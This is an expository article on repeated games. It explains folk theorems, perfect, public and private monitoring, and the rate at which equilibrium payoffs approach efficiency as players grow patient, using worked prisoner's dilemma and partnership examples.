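# How repeated-game payoffs approach efficiency as players grow patient, and how monitoring affects the approach

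## Repeated games, patience and what players observe

A repeated game is a model of a long relationship. The same players play the same *stage game* in every period and may base each choice on what they saw before. For example, two firms might set prices every month, or two partners might decide every week how hard to work. Players who care only about their own payoffs may still cooperate, because conduct today can be rewarded or punished tomorrow. How fully they can cooperate depends on their patience and on how well they see what the others have done. As Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) explain in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, players must observe something about each other's actions so that future play can depend on present behavior, and they must be patient so that differences in future play matter to them now.

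### A prisoner's dilemma and its payoffs

One stage game is enough to introduce most of the ideas. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. If the game is played once, both players therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

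To compare whole streams of payoffs, theorists use a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A player who earns x₁ in the first period, x₂ in the second and so on has the *average discounted payoff*

(1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the discounted sum on the same scale as stage-game payoffs, so a player who gets 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2. This average also equals 1 − δ times today's payoff plus δ times the *continuation payoff*, the expected average payoff from the next period on. At δ = 0.98, today's payoff has a weight of 2 percent and the continuation payoff has a weight of 98 percent.

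On a graph with player 1's average payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the four cells of the table are the corners of a rhombus. This rhombus, including its interior, is the *feasible payoff set*. Its long diagonal runs from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), and its short one from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Players can reach the points between the corners by moving among the cells over time, or by using a coin toss that both can see to pick the cell. The shared coin matters in some games because players who randomize independently cannot reach every feasible payoff in a single play (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games*).

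The *efficient frontier* consists of the two upper-right edges of the rhombus, where neither player can gain without the other losing. These edges meet at (2, 2). Along either edge away from that point, one player loses three units for each unit the other gains.

Self-interested players cannot sustain every payoff pair in the rhombus. A player who always defects gets at least 0, and an opponent who always defects can keep that player from getting more. Zero is therefore each player's *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Removing the pairs that give either player less than 0 leaves a region with corners (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). At (8/3, 0), for instance, both players cooperate a third of the time, and the rest of the time player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates.

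### Patience when players see everything

Suppose that each player sees exactly what the other did. Let both cooperate until someone defects, and let both defect forever after that. A player who goes along with this plan gets 2. A player who defects gets 3 once, with weight 1 − δ, and 0 from then on. Going along is at least as good when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat is credible, since the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect. The plan is therefore a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone after any possible history, including histories that the plan rules out. No other plan can sustain an average of (2, 2) when δ is below 1/3. That average requires joint cooperation in every period, and no punishment can push a player's payoff below 0, so a player this impatient always gains by defecting for the immediate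 3.

The condition has another form that carries over to harder cases. Defecting gains a player 1 today, weighted by 1 − δ, and lowers the player's continuation payoff from 2 to 0, weighted by δ. As δ approaches 1, the weighted gain approaches 0 and the weighted loss approaches 2. Because nobody defects, the players never carry out the punishment, so the threat of it doesn't reduce their payoffs.

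In the 1970s, the economist James Friedman showed that permanent reversion to a one-shot equilibrium can support any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minmax payoff. They proved that, for any such payoffs, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs. This is the *folk theorem* for perfect monitoring, and it means that players with enough patience, though still finite, can reach these payoffs without any loss. The proof allows the players a public coin toss; without one, the result holds to within any chosen margin.

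In the two-player construction, each player responds to a deviation by holding the other to the minmax payoff for a set number of periods, and then both return to the original path. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that both players would rather complete it than restart it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, holding the other player to the minmax payoff means defecting, so Friedman's simpler threat is enough. In other games, this punishment can also hurt the punisher, who then needs an incentive to carry it out.

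With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minmax one another at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the punishers afterwards with slightly higher payoffs, which is possible only if one player's payoff can change independently of another's. They therefore assume that the feasible payoff set has as many dimensions as there are players. Their counterexample without this assumption is a game in which all three players always receive the same payoff. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are.

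### What the players see

A *monitoring structure* specifies the possible signals, their probabilities after each combination of actions, and who sees them. Under *perfect monitoring*, the signal is the combination of actions itself, as when two shops post their prices in their windows.

*Public monitoring* means that all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a partnership with public monitoring. Each partner works or shirks, neither sees the other's choice, and both see at the end of the period whether the joint result was good or bad. A good result has probability *p* if both worked, a smaller probability *q* if only one did, and a still smaller probability *r* if neither did. The payoffs in the table are then expected values. A partner's realized payoff in each period can depend only on that partner's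 own effort and the result, since otherwise it would reveal more about the other partner's choice.

Under *private monitoring* each player sees only their own signal. The leading example is secret price cutting, which motivates the analysis in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998). A firm in a cartel cannot see its rivals' secret discounts, only its own sales, which also vary by chance. After a month of poor sales, a firm may suspect cheating while another firm whose sales were good does not, so the two disagree about whether there is anything to punish.

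Monitoring has *full support* if every signal can occur after every combination of actions. The partnership has this property when *p* is below 1 and *r* is above 0, because hard work then sometimes ends in a bad result and shirking sometimes ends in a good one, so neither result proves what the partners did. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) call this assumption crucial to their results in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*. It rules out perfect monitoring, where a defection produces a signal that cooperation never could.

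### Why noise makes incentives costly

Suppose the partners work until the first bad result and shirk forever after. If, for example, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.6 and δ = 0.98, the average payoff v solves v = 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9 × v, which gives about 0.34 instead of 2. At δ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.18. Greater patience makes this plan worse because a bad result is certain to come eventually, and patient partners give more weight to the long aftermath.

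In equilibrium each partner is confident that the other worked, so both attribute a bad result to bad luck. They still cannot agree to overlook it, because if they overlooked every bad result, shirking would carry no penalty and both would shirk. With full support, any signal that triggers a punishment severe enough to deter deviation will sometimes occur when nobody has deviated.

The partners can do much better with a milder penalty. Shirking gains 1 today, or 0.02 after weighting, and raises the probability of a bad result from 0.1 to 0.4. To deter it, a bad result needs to lower the continuation payoff by 0.02/(0.98 × 0.3), about 0.068. They can arrange this by tossing a public coin after each bad result and switching to permanent shirking about 4 percent of the time. Their average payoff is then 2 − 0.1/0.3, or about 1.67.

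That figure stays the same at every higher δ. More patience allows a smaller penalty each time, in proportion to 1 − δ, but the weight of each period shrinks in the same proportion and the penalty recurs. The inefficiency persists partly because punishment lowers both partners' payoffs. If players can use the signals to distinguish one player's deviation from another's, a punishment can transfer payoff between them instead of destroying it. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals under a condition of this kind in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*.

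*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) treats punishing an innocent player as a Type I error in a statistical test. In its model, players continually test whether the others are keeping to an agreed pattern of play, and switch to permanent punishment when the evidence of a deviation is strong enough. One of the paper's examples is anti-doping enforcement, in which the authorities compare an athlete's biological markers over time with natural variation. An authority that acts on such evidence will occasionally sanction a clean athlete. A stricter standard of proof makes these mistakes rarer, but it also lets more cheating go unpunished or continue for longer before anyone acts.

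### Equilibrium with public signals, and the speed of convergence

When signals are public, most of the theory considers only strategies that depend on past public signals, and not on players' private memory of their own actions. A *perfect public equilibrium* is a combination of such strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone after any public history. Under perfect monitoring, it is the same as a subgame perfect equilibrium. The restriction excludes some equilibria, but Hörner and Takahashi (2016), who study the prisoner's dilemma above in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, accept perfect public equilibrium as the only tractable concept for their problem.

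Repeated games with public monitoring are tractable because the players share the same record, so the game that remains after any public history has the same form as the original game. When signals are private, the players no longer have this shared record. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2001) contrasts the well-explored public case with the private one, about which little had been known until shortly before.

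A folk theorem describes equilibrium payoffs in the limit as δ approaches 1, but not how close they are to that limit at a given δ, such as 0.98. The *rate of convergence* partly answers this question. Payoffs converge at a rate of at least (1 − δ)^s if their distance from the limit stays below K(1 − δ)^s for some constant K and all δ close to 1. One can measure the distance for a single target, such as (2, 2), or for the whole set of limit payoffs, in which case the target that is hardest to approach determines the rate. If players attain the target exactly once δ is close enough to 1, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, convergence is faster than any power of 1 − δ.

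| Power | Value at δ = 0.98 | δ at which the value is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − δ | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| (1 − δ)^(1/2) | 0.14 | 0.9999 |
| (1 − δ)^(1/4) | 0.38 | 0.99999999 |

To halve the value, the players have to halve 1 − δ when the exponent is 1, divide it by 4 when the exponent is 1/2, and divide it by 16 when the exponent is 1/4. The differences are large at realistic levels of patience. Hörner and Takahashi use 1 − δ = 2 percent because applied macroeconomists often do. In the prisoner's dilemma at that δ, players with perfect monitoring attain (2, 2) exactly, while under noisy public monitoring with full support the loss is of the order of 14 percent. That figure leaves out the constant K, which multiplies every entry in the middle column. Hörner and Takahashi leave open how K depends on the payoffs and the signals, so the rate shows how fast the loss shrinks as patience grows but does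 not determine the loss at any particular δ.

Theorists have drawn four views of monitoring from results like these. On the view that goes back to Fudenberg and colleagues, if players can identify deviators from the signals, patient players can get as close to efficiency as they like, and the amount of noise does not affect the limit. Hörner and Takahashi hold that noise still determines how fast payoffs approach that limit. A third group of results, on games in which players learn the signals late or never, supports the view that hiding signals helps, because players who know less about the current state of play have fewer ways to exploit it. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue in their 2023 paper that patience matters only relative to the precision of monitoring, so even very patient players will fail to cooperate if the signals are poor enough. All four views rest on theorems that are consistent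 with one another. They differ in their assumptions about signals and payoffs, and in whether the limit that matters is the one in which players grow patient while monitoring stays fixed or the one in which both change together.

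## The view that patience is enough when signals identify the deviator

In the first section, partners who punished each other jointly lost a third of a unit per period, and more patience did not reduce the loss. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin attribute such losses to signals that do not reveal who defected. A noisier version of the same partnership shows why the loss persists and what removes it.

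### A loss that patience does not reduce

Suppose both partners see one joint result, which is bad with probability 0.2 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. They always punish together, so they have the same continuation payoff after every result. Let v be the highest payoff that each can reach in this way. The continuation payoff after a good result is then at most v. Let L be the amount by which the continuation payoff falls below v after a bad result.

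Defecting gains a partner 1 today and raises the probability of a bad result by 0.3. To deter it, the partners need

δ × 0.3 × L ≥ 1 − δ.

If they cooperate today, their payoff satisfies

v ≤ (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(v − 0.2 × L), or (1 − δ)(2 − v) ≥ δ × 0.2 × L.

Substituting the smallest possible L into the second condition gives 2 − v ≥ 0.2/0.3. The factor 1 − δ cancels, so the best payoff is 2 − 0.2/0.3, or about 1.33, however patient the partners are. They can reach it once δ is at least 5/7 by using the same kind of coin toss after each bad result as in the first section.

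Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, derives the general formula for this loss, which depends only on how informative a bad result is. Here a bad result is 2.5 times as likely after a defection, so the loss is 1/(2.5 − 1). In the first section's example it was four times as likely, so the loss was 1/(4 − 1).

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) gave an early result of this kind. Two partners choose how much effort to make, and the probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. They share the proceeds equally, and effort costs each partner a constant times its square. When that constant is 2.8, the efficient efforts give each partner about 0.36, while the one-shot equilibrium gives about 0.27. In the repeated game, the partners' payoffs cannot average more than 0.30, whatever the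 discount factor. The paper proves this for strategies without randomization and states that the proof extends to the rest. In the equilibrium that reaches 0.30, both partners work so hard that success is certain, and a failure would therefore prove that someone had shirked. They never have to punish, but their payoffs fall short of the efficient level because they work too hard.

The same partners can reach full efficiency if they do not discount the future at all. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore jumps when discounting disappears, so results for infinitely patient players may not hold for very patient ones.

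Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods and a shorter delay before players learn the accumulated information. In one of their models, as Wolitzky presents it, bad news about a partnership arrives at random, at rate β while both partners cooperate and at a higher rate μ if one defects. As periods shorten, the best payoff from joint punishment approaches 2 − β/(μ − β), if the partners are patient enough to cooperate at all. This is the same loss formula, with arrival rates in place of probabilities.

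### Equilibrium payoffs as a set that generates itself

The calculation of the 1.33 used only today's actions and the continuation payoff after each result, without describing a complete strategy. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, turned this reasoning into a general method they called *self-generation*.

Take a set W of payoff combinations, with one payoff for each player, and pick a combination v from it. The question is whether the players can achieve v by choosing some actions a today and then receiving continuation payoffs w(y) that depend on the public signal y. They can if three conditions hold:

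1. *Promise keeping*: today's payoffs and the expected continuation payoffs average to v. With u(a) for today's payoffs and p(y | a) for the probability of signal y, this means v = (1 − δ)u(a) + δ Σ p(y | a)w(y), where the sum runs over all signals.
2. *Incentive compatibility*: no player can get more than their part of v by choosing a different action today, given the same rule w for continuation payoffs.
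3. Every w(y) is itself in W.

W is self-generating if the players can achieve every v in W in this way. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is a perfect public equilibrium payoff. To achieve v, the players choose suitable actions and observe the signal y. The continuation payoff w(y) is also in W, so they can achieve it in the same way, and likewise in every later period. This gives a plan for every sequence of signals, and incentive compatibility ensures that no player gains by departing from it in any period. The set must be bounded because otherwise players could justify any payoff by promising ever larger ones in later periods and never delivering them.

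The line from (0, 0) to (4/3, 4/3) is such a set in the partnership with one joint result. To achieve (0, 0), both partners defect today and expect (0, 0) again. To achieve (4/3, 4/3) at δ = 0.98, they cooperate and expect 4/3 each after a good result and about 1.265 after a bad one. A partner then gets 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.8 × 1.333 + 0.2 × 1.265) from cooperating and 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.5 × 1.333 + 0.5 × 1.265) from defecting, and both equal 4/3. The partners produce the 1.265, like any other point between the ends of the line, by tossing a public coin to choose one of the ends. Abreu and his co-authors called solutions that use only such extreme points *bang-bang*, and showed that it is often enough to consider only these.

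The set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs is the largest bounded self-generating set. In principle, one can compute it for any δ by starting with the feasible payoffs and repeatedly removing those that the players cannot achieve with continuation payoffs in the current set, but this seldom gives a formula. Hörner and Takahashi remarked in 2016 that nobody had improved on this characterization in the quarter century since its publication. Most later progress concerns the limit as δ approaches 1.

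### Moving payoff from one player to the other

With a single joint result, the partners can't avoid the loss by punishing only one of them. If a bad result moves future payoff from player 1 to player 2, player 1 has more reason to cooperate but player 2 has less, since player 2 gains from bad results.

Suppose instead that each partner's work has its own result, and both partners see both results. Each result is bad with probability 0.2 if the partner responsible cooperates and 0.5 if that partner defects. Given the partners' actions, the two results are independent. Theorists call this arrangement a *product structure*.

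Wolitzky first lets the partners pay each other money. A partner whose result is bad pays the other 1/0.3, or 10/3. Defecting raises a partner's expected payment by 0.3 × 10/3 = 1, which cancels the gain from defecting. Each cooperating partner pays 0.2 × 10/3 = 2/3 per period on average. This equals the loss under joint punishment, but the other partner receives the payment, so each ends up with 2. When a refusal to pay ends cooperation forever, both are willing to pay if δ is at least 5/8.

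Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed that patient players can do nearly as well without money by transferring continuation payoff instead. The required transfer is 10/3 in units of the one-period weight, or about 0.068 at δ = 0.98. The partners can make this transfer by changing how often one of them later cooperates while the other defects.

The partners cannot do this without loss from (2, 2), because the efficient frontier has a corner there and a partner who gives up three units passes on only one. They instead aim slightly lower, at a point on the boundary of a smooth set inside the feasible payoffs. One such set is a circle of radius 1 that touches both efficient edges from below. Its highest point on the diagonal gives each partner about 1.917. Near this point the circle is almost a straight line along which one partner gains what the other loses. A step of length s along that line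 leaves the circle by only about s²/2, so the transfer loses no total payoff to first order.

This small departure still matters because the continuation payoffs have to stay inside the circle. Cooperation gives the partners 2 today, slightly more than the 1.917 they are due, so their average continuation payoff is slightly below 1.917, just inside the circle. This leaves the continuation payoffs some room to move sideways. The table compares that room with the sideways step required after a bad result for one partner, both as distances on the payoff graph.

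| δ | Step required | Room inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

At δ = 0.98 the step is too long, but at 0.99 it just fits. As patience rises, the required step shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − δ, while the room shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ, so the step fits at every δ close enough to 1. Proving that the whole disc is self-generating requires repeating this argument at every other boundary point, with different actions for different points. When δ is close enough to 1, the argument works at all of them, so every payoff combination in the disc is an equilibrium payoff.

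### What the signals must satisfy

The argument does not need separate results for each player. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin use two conditions on the probabilities of the public signals. Both require that different actions produce *linearly independent* lists of signal probabilities, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights allowed.

*Individual full rank* holds for a player if, with the other players' actions fixed, the signal distributions produced by that player's different actions are linearly independent. The player then cannot hide a deviation, even by randomizing among several other actions. Some continuation payoffs will therefore make the player willing to take the intended action, although they may be very large.

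*Pairwise full rank* is a condition on the lists of two players taken together. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n lists, one for each action. At most m + n − 1 of them can be linearly independent, because the list of signal probabilities when nobody deviates appears in both players' groups. The condition holds if this maximum is reached. Players can then also distinguish a deviation by one player from a deviation by the other.

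The partnership with one joint result satisfies individual full rank, since the probabilities of a good and a bad result are 0.8 and 0.2 after cooperation and 0.5 and 0.5 after a defection. It fails pairwise full rank because a defection by either partner gives the same probabilities, which leaves two independent lists where the condition requires three. With separate results, there are four possible signals:

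| | Both good | Only 1's result bad | Only 2's result bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

No row is a weighted sum of the other two, so pairwise full rank holds. The players need only signals that are relatively more likely when one partner defects than when the other does, so it doesn't matter that no signal proves who defected.

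Pairwise full rank requires at least m + n − 1 different signals. In the game of Radner and colleagues, each partner can choose from a continuum of efforts, but the only public outcomes are success and failure. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin attribute the game's inefficiency to this shortage of outcomes, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010). The post also reports that if there are at least as many public outcomes as any two players' combined number of actions, almost every game has some combination of actions, possibly randomized, with pairwise full rank.

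### The folk theorem for public signals

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the feasible payoffs giving everyone at least the minmax payoff form a set with as many dimensions as there are players, and that every efficient combination of actions has pairwise full rank for every pair of players. Then, for any payoffs in the interior of that set that give everyone more than some equilibrium of the stage game, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, a perfect public equilibrium gives the players exactly these payoffs. A stronger version covers all payoffs in the interior. It also requires that the players can detect deviations by those who carry out a minmax punishment, and individual full rank for every combination of unrandomized actions is enough for this. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint defection is the stage-game equilibrium and gives the minmax payoffs,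 so both versions cover the same payoffs.

Efficient payoffs lie on the edge of the feasible set, not in its interior, so the theorem guarantees only that players can get as close to them as they like. Hörner and Takahashi cite a result by Azevedo and Moreira that, under imperfect monitoring, players can exactly attain the whole frontier only in an exceptional class of two-player games.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin also give a weaker condition, *pairwise identifiability*, under which some of a player's actions may produce the same signals, as long as the players can still distinguish one player's deviations from another's. It is useful when a player has more actions than there are signals. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of the lemma that links this condition to lossless transfers. The *Erratum* to the 1994 paper gives a correct proof of the lemma as originally stated.

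The same method extends to any number of players. If transfers between each pair can motivate a combination of actions, then transfers within the whole group can do so for any weights that count at least two players' payoffs. When the weights count only one player, that player has no one to exchange transfers with. But in the combination of actions that maximizes their payoff, they are already playing their best reply, so they need no incentive, and the others' continuation payoffs can vary freely.

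### The highest payoff in each direction

Fudenberg and Levine developed a method for computing what patient players can achieve even when the rank conditions fail. It first appeared in a 1989 working paper, which they published as *Efficiency and observability with long-run and short-run players* (1994). The method also covers games in which some participants play only once, such as a firm's passing customers.

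The procedure starts by choosing a direction, which is a weight for each player's payoff. Equal weights measure the players' total payoff. For each combination of actions today, one finds the target payoffs with the highest weighted total that satisfy promise keeping and incentive compatibility, with the added requirement that no continuation payoffs have a higher weighted total than the target. Continuation payoffs can therefore shift payoff between players or lower the weighted total, but not raise it. The highest weighted total over all combinations of actions is the *maximal score* in that direction.

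In the partnership with one joint result and equal weights, joint cooperation yields 4 today. To deter defection, each partner must lose 10/3 after a bad result, in units of the one-period weight. Neither partner can gain what the other loses, because both need the same incentive. The partners therefore destroy 20/3 with probability 0.2, or 4/3 on average, which leaves a score of 8/3. If only one partner cooperates, the score is 2, and randomizing does not raise it above 8/3 at these probabilities. With separate results, one partner can gain what the other loses, so joint cooperation scores the full 4.

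Each maximal score excludes all payoffs above a straight line, or above a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart when there are more players. Let Q be the set of payoffs that no direction excludes. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* that Q contains all perfect public equilibrium payoffs at every δ. If Q has as many dimensions as there are long-run players, the equilibrium payoffs also fill it as δ approaches 1. So no perfect public equilibrium of the joint-result partnership gives the two partners more than 8/3 in total, even if it treats them unequally. The 1.33 from joint punishment was therefore the best possible average.

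The scores do not depend on δ. At a higher δ, smaller variation in continuation payoffs can preserve the same incentives. The method therefore replaces a problem about infinite sequences of play with a family of one-period linear programs. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg et al., 2007) extends the method to games in which Q has fewer dimensions.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. The original program finds the continuation payoffs that motivate the players with the smallest loss. Its dual finds deviations that the players could not attribute to any one player, and the loss equals the largest weighted gain from such deviations. In the joint-result partnership, the dual puts equal weight on a defection by each partner, because both change the signal probabilities in the same way. That weight can be at most 0.2/0.3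 = 2/3, since a larger one would imply a negative probability of a bad result. Each defection gains 1, so the loss is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, as before. With separate results, the only such weights are zero, so there is no loss.

In *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set*, Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2014) gave a dual characterization of the whole limit set and derived the 1994 folk theorem as a corollary. Their results also apply to stochastic games, in which the stage game can change from period to period. They proved that the limit set has flat sides and finitely many corners if players never randomize, but may not if they do, even in a repeated game with two players.

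### Why noise drops out, and how much patience that takes

The strongest version of the view is that once the rank conditions hold, the amount of noise has no effect on the limit. Suppose a partner's result is bad with probability 0.2 after cooperation and, instead of 0.5, only 0.21 after a defection. The signals are almost useless for judging a single period, but the lists of probabilities are still linearly independent. The partners need a transfer of 1/0.01 = 100 instead of 10/3, but it still cancels on average, and the maximal score is still 4. With one joint result, the same change would make cooperation impossible, because the loss would be 0.2/0.01 = 20. Noise therefore affects the limit only when players have to destroy payoff to provide incentives.

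This conclusion depends on the order of the limits. The theorem fixes the signal probabilities and then raises δ as far as needed, so a transfer of any size eventually becomes small compared with future payoffs. It does not show how close to 1 δ has to be. In the circle example, the transfer at the point worth 1.917 to each partner fits once δ reaches about 0.9895. If the effect of a defection on the signal is 30 times smaller, so that it raises the probability of a bad result by only 0.01, the transfer does not fit until δ reaches about 0.99999. This makes the required 1 − δ about 900 times smaller.

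The rank conditions are the same in both cases because they require only that certain lists of probabilities differ, however slightly. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how strongly a deviation shifts the signal probabilities, and show that the smallest such shift equals the slack in a standard identification condition. The 1994 theorem requires only that this slack be positive. But how patient the players must be depends on the size of the slack, and so does how well the limit describes players with a discount factor such as 0.98.

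## The view that noise still sets the speed

Under the 1994 folk theorem, patient players can get as close to the efficient frontier as they like, but usually not onto it. Hörner and Takahashi found that, with noisy public signals, the remaining loss at a corner of the feasible set such as (2, 2) shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ.

### Why noise rules out exact efficiency

This view starts from a negative result that Fudenberg and colleagues proved alongside the folk theorem. Under full support, players cannot exactly attain an *extreme* payoff at any δ below 1 unless it is already an equilibrium payoff of the stage game. Extreme payoffs are the corners of the feasible set, which are not averages of other feasible payoffs.

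In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that some equilibrium gives both players exactly 2. No feasible payoffs add up to more than 4, so today's payoffs must be (2, 2), and so must the continuation payoffs after every signal that can occur. Under full support, every signal can occur when both players cooperate. The continuation payoffs are therefore (2, 2) whatever the signal, and a player who defects gains 1 today and loses nothing later. Both players would defect, which contradicts the assumption.

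This argument does not apply under perfect monitoring, because the signal that reveals a defection never occurs while both players cooperate, so they can attach any punishment to it without lowering their average payoff. The argument also need not apply to efficient payoffs that are not corners. Fudenberg et al. give a sufficient condition for attaining efficient outcomes exactly, in equilibria whose continuation payoffs all lie on the frontier. This is possible on a straight stretch of the frontier, where continuation payoffs can differ and still average to an efficient point.

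*The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate* (Kawahara, 2019) makes a small correction to the original statement of the negative result. The 1994 paper assumed that at every unrandomized combination of actions that produces the target payoff, some player gains by deviating. Kawahara's counterexample is a game with four actions per player, in which four combinations give both players 3. At each of them, one player could get 4 by deviating. But if each player tosses a coin to choose between their first two actions, any such deviation yields 4 or 0 with equal probability, so nobody gains by it. The payoff (3, 3) is then a stage-game equilibrium payoff, and players can attain it at any δ. The assumption must therefore cover randomized actions as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, only joint cooperation produces (2, 2), so the correction makes no difference.

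### The geometry of the square root

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games*, explain why players who cannot reach (2, 2) also cannot come very close to it unless they are very patient. Players whose average payoffs are close to an extreme point must choose the corresponding actions almost all the time. With full support, they must do so even after unlikely signals, so their future play can hardly depend on the signals. Such small differences in future play can deter a deviation only if the players are very patient.

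To derive a rate from this reasoning, let v be the best equilibrium payoff on the diagonal. Suppose that v lies at a distance d below (2, 2), and that the boundary of the set of equilibrium payoffs near v is a circular arc of radius r.

Deterring defection requires continuation payoffs to shift between players depending on the signal. Defecting gains a player 1 today, with weight 1 − δ, and continuation payoffs have weight δ, so each player's continuation payoffs after different signals must differ by at least (1 − δ)/δ.

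The players can afford only a small step inward from the boundary. Cooperation gives them (2, 2) today, which is better than v by the distance d. Promise keeping then puts the average continuation payoff below v by

h = d(1 − δ)/δ.

The final step is to find how much sideways room there is at that depth. A straight line that crosses the circle at depth h has a length x inside it, and by Pythagoras

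(x/2)² + (r − h)² = r².

When h is small, x is therefore about 2√(2rh), which is of the order of √(rd(1 − δ)). For the continuation payoffs to fit, x must be at least of the order of 1 − δ. Squaring both quantities and dividing by 1 − δ shows that *rd must be at least of the order of 1 − δ*.

In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) present the problem as choosing a circle inside the feasible set that makes d as small as possible while keeping rd at least of the order of 1 − δ. A larger circle has a flatter edge, which leaves more room for sideways movement, but it does not reach as far into a corner. At (2, 2), the highest point of a circle that touches both efficient edges is about 0.118r from the corner, so r can be at most about 8.5d. Then rd is at most about 8.5d², so d² must be at least of the order of 1 − δ, and the loss is of the order of (1 − δ)^(1/2). If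 the feasible set had a smoothly curved edge, the circle would not have to shrink with d, and the loss could vanish faster.

The partnership with separate results, in which a defection raises the probability of a bad result from 0.2 to 0.5, provides a numerical example. In the previous section, the circle had a fixed radius of 1, so the loss at its highest point stayed at 0.083 per partner once the transfers fitted. More patient partners can use a smaller circle that reaches further into the corner. The table gives the smallest radius at which the same transfers fit at the circle's highest point.

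| δ | Radius of the circle | Loss per partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.026 |
| 0.9999 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

Each tenfold reduction in 1 − δ divides the loss by about 3.2, the square root of 10.

The calculation covers only the highest point. If a circle touches the efficient edges, the continuation payoffs at the points of contact would have to be identical, so a set that works at every point must stay away from the edges. Hörner and Takahashi construct one by shrinking the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax by an amount proportional to r, then rounding its corners with radius r. The extra loss is also proportional to r, so the exponent stays at 1/2.

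Noisy signals trigger transfers even when nobody has defected, and the partners must give up a little total payoff to keep those transfers inside a curved boundary. Hörner and Takahashi call this surplus destruction. Noise could also lower payoffs if players had to randomize between actions to make deviations detectable. Hörner and Takahashi's rank assumptions exclude that loss, so the square root reflects only surplus destruction.

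### A loss that no public equilibrium avoids

To prove that the loss is unavoidable, Hörner and Takahashi use circles that cut off the corner of the feasible set. They do this because nobody has a formula for the shape of the equilibrium payoff set, and its edge near (2, 2) need not be circular. For each small number c, they draw a circle around (2 − c, 2 − c) with a radius of about 1.30c. It crosses both efficient edges but stops about 0.11c short of (2, 2).

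Since no equilibrium gives exactly (2, 2), for each δ close to 1 there is a largest c at which the cut-off corner contains no equilibrium payoffs. At this c, some equilibrium payoff lies on the arc. Continuation payoffs are also equilibrium payoffs, so none lies beyond the arc, and the same comparison of sideways room with incentives applies at that payoff. The room is of order c(1 − δ)^(1/2), and incentives require room of at least order 1 − δ. So c must be at least of order (1 − δ)^(1/2), and so must the distance from (2, 2).

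This comparison requires full support. Promise keeping limits only how far continuation payoffs fall below the target on average. If every signal has probability at least η, no single continuation payoff can fall short by more than 1/η times that average. But if a signal could occur only after a defection, players could attach a severe punishment to it without lowering their equilibrium payoffs.

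The result is Hörner and Takahashi's Proposition 4. In the prisoner's dilemma with full-support public monitoring, there is a constant κ above 0 such that, at every δ below 1, every perfect public equilibrium payoff is at least κ(1 − δ)^(1/2) away from (2, 2). They note that the argument still holds after small changes in the payoffs and works for various other games. Separate results for each partner don't improve the exponent either.

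Kawahara extends the lower bound to every finite game and every extreme payoff that is not a stage-game equilibrium payoff. The result also needs less noise. Every signal must be possible after the actions that produce that payoff, but some signals may be impossible after other actions.

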